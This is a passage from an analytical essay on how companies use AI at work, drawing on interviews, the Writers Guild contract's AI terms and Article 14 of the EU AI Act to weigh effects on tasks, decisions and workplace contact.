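Interviewees often said what a particular use of AI had achieved. In 55 per cent of those cases it increased the company's output by speeding up work, improving products or making new ones possible, and in 19 per cent it cut costs. Workers benefited directly in only 7 per cent, nearly always through less tedious work, and gained more rest in 1 per cent.

Some workers respond by hiding how AI helps them. One executive complained that employees wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend ten hours a week walking the dog. A paralegal whose AI-drafted letters were better than colleagues' letters refused to share the method. Both reactions are reasonable, but they keep colleagues from learning from each other.

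One company introduced AI to check documents against its approval rules. The tool was designed to assist, since people still did the reviews, but the company hoped to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 per cent. Managers then found it hard to persuade reviewers to take on twice the work, and considered offering gift cards. Some reviewers finished a document in two minutes while others still took more than ten. The fast reviewers may be using the tool well or approving whatever it suggests, and a target based on speed alone would reward both.

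The company had to choose a pace of work as well as a tool, as Amazon did with its warehouse robots. AI also makes it easier to enforce a pace. One supervisor began each day with an AI-generated report on everyone's workload and error rate, and could ask an employee to explain a dip in a single hour. Few employees would want more of this kind of contact with colleagues.

### Reorganised jobs and the people in them

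Interviewees tended to value uses of AI most where the company had also reorganised work. Some companies merged the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Others had one salesperson handle each customer from first contact to after-sales service. Interviewees rated both the value and the amount of change themselves, and managers who have reorganised a department have a motive to say it was worth it.

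When a company merges jobs, customers deal with one person who knows the whole history, which many customers would prefer, but the employee has fewer colleagues to hand work to, argue with or learn from.

At a construction company, the project manager used to phone every site each morning, collect progress reports and turn them into a daily summary for clients. An AI agent has replaced the manager in this task, and the manager now uses the time to talk to clients about the problems that matter more to them. The site staff no longer have a daily call with the manager. That loss is small if the calls were only about how much concrete had gone in, but a foreman might also have used them to mention that something looked wrong.

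When AI became able to draft some documents that junior lawyers used to write from scratch, one law firm had junior and senior lawyers review and revise the drafts together. This gives juniors more time with experienced colleagues than drafting alone did. It is the most promising response to deskilling in the interviews, but it takes up expensive hours of lawyers' time, and nobody knows yet whether people who learn by correcting drafts become as good as those who learned by writing them.

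AI also made some contact worse. Interviewees spoke of "Claude grenades", long AI-written messages that take seconds to send and many minutes to understand. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of instructions. Someone also told colleagues that they would not read AI emails from them.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Junior technical posts have made up a smaller share of its hiring. Output per person has risen, but even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. This resembles the supervisory work Bainbridge described. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and less on technical knowledge, but it is unclear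 where people will acquire that judgment if firms hire fewer beginners.

### An assistant for electricians

Most of these companies bought a general-purpose AI and then worked out how to use it. Schneider Electric, a French maker of electrical equipment, has a specialised assistant for electricians and engineers, the kind of tool Acemoglu wants more of. It reportedly halves the time they spend writing reports.

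For somebody who spends eight hours of a 40-hour week on reports, halving that time would free four hours, or a tenth of the week. The employer could use those hours for more site visits or longer conversations with customers, or it could employ fewer people. Doing less of the writing is as unlikely to reduce an electrician's pay as a care worker's. But engineers might miss mistakes that they would have noticed while writing the report, which was the Dutch doctor's worry about AI scribes. A single figure for time saved doesn't show any of these effects, or how the reports compare in quality.

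### Is it the wrong question?

In *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* (MIT Sloan, October 2026), Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan, who teach at the school, argue that the choice between automating and augmenting is outdated. It made sense when AI helped employees with single tasks, they say, but agents can now carry out whole workflows, often with people supervising them. They think leaders should ask how to redesign a few valuable workflows to help the company grow through new products, markets and jobs, and not only how to cut costs.

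The interviews partly support this. Companies got more from AI when they reorganised work, and mostly used it to produce more. Classifying each task as either assisted or replaced would have missed that the construction manager's job improved because an AI agent took over part of it.

But a growing company may still need fewer workers. If new products raise its sales by 30 per cent and agents raise output per worker by 40 per cent, it needs fewer people, even though it has done what Kellogg and Ramakrishnan recommend. Many of the 58 companies said they expected something similar, growth without hiring.

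Some employers also have no room to grow. A nursing home with full beds and fixed fees can't sell more nights. If an agent could run its monitoring, records and rota, the home would still have to decide whether staff should walk the rounds, so it would face the old question of who does the task. Kellogg and Ramakrishnan want to leave behind the distinction between assisting and replacing workers, but in the payroll study it separates occupations that are losing young workers from those that aren't. They are right that the distinction is a poor way to plan a company's strategy, but it remains useful for judging how the strategy will affect staff.

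### Rules that bind employers

The economists who think the market supplies too few assistive tools want governments to change firms' incentives. A few rules restrict employers more directly.

The best-known is in the contract that the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, won after its 2023 strike. Under its terms:

- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees.
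- Text written by AI does not count as a writer's work or as source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or rights.
- A studio has to tell a writer if material it hands over came from AI.

The 2023 contract does not forbid studios to generate scripts with AI, but it protects the task of writing indirectly, by ensuring that a studio gains little from starting with an AI draft and calling the writer's job a rewrite. It protects the writer's decision about tools more firmly. The AI terms do not protect contact among writers, but the staffing terms do, by requiring a minimum of three to six writers on many television series, depending on the number of episodes, unless one person writes the whole season. The contract ran until 1 May 2026, and a successor followed it.

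The European Union's AI Act applies to far more people. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers. Developers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The article also mentions overreliance, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The supervisor's daily report on each employee's errors would probably fall under these rules in Europe.

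Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of decisions, mostly those made about workers. It gives a job applicant some assurance that a person can overrule the software, but it doesn't stop an employer from giving the applicant's future tasks to a machine. It also can't ensure that oversight improves decisions. In laboratory studies, people who could override an AI that outperformed them often made the results worse. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for employment uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date applies to them.

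| Rule | Tasks | Decisions | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters' AI terms (2023) | Indirectly, through credit and rights | Yes, the writer decides whether to use AI | No |
| Minimum number of writers (2023) | Yes, for some series | No | Yes, among colleagues |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Yes, a person can override the system | No |

Neither rule about AI protects the time that workers spend with the people they serve. Japan's requirement of one care worker or nurse for every three nursing-home residents comes closer, although it was not written with AI in mind. But it counts the staff a home employs, so a home could meet it even if they all worked at screens instead of with residents.
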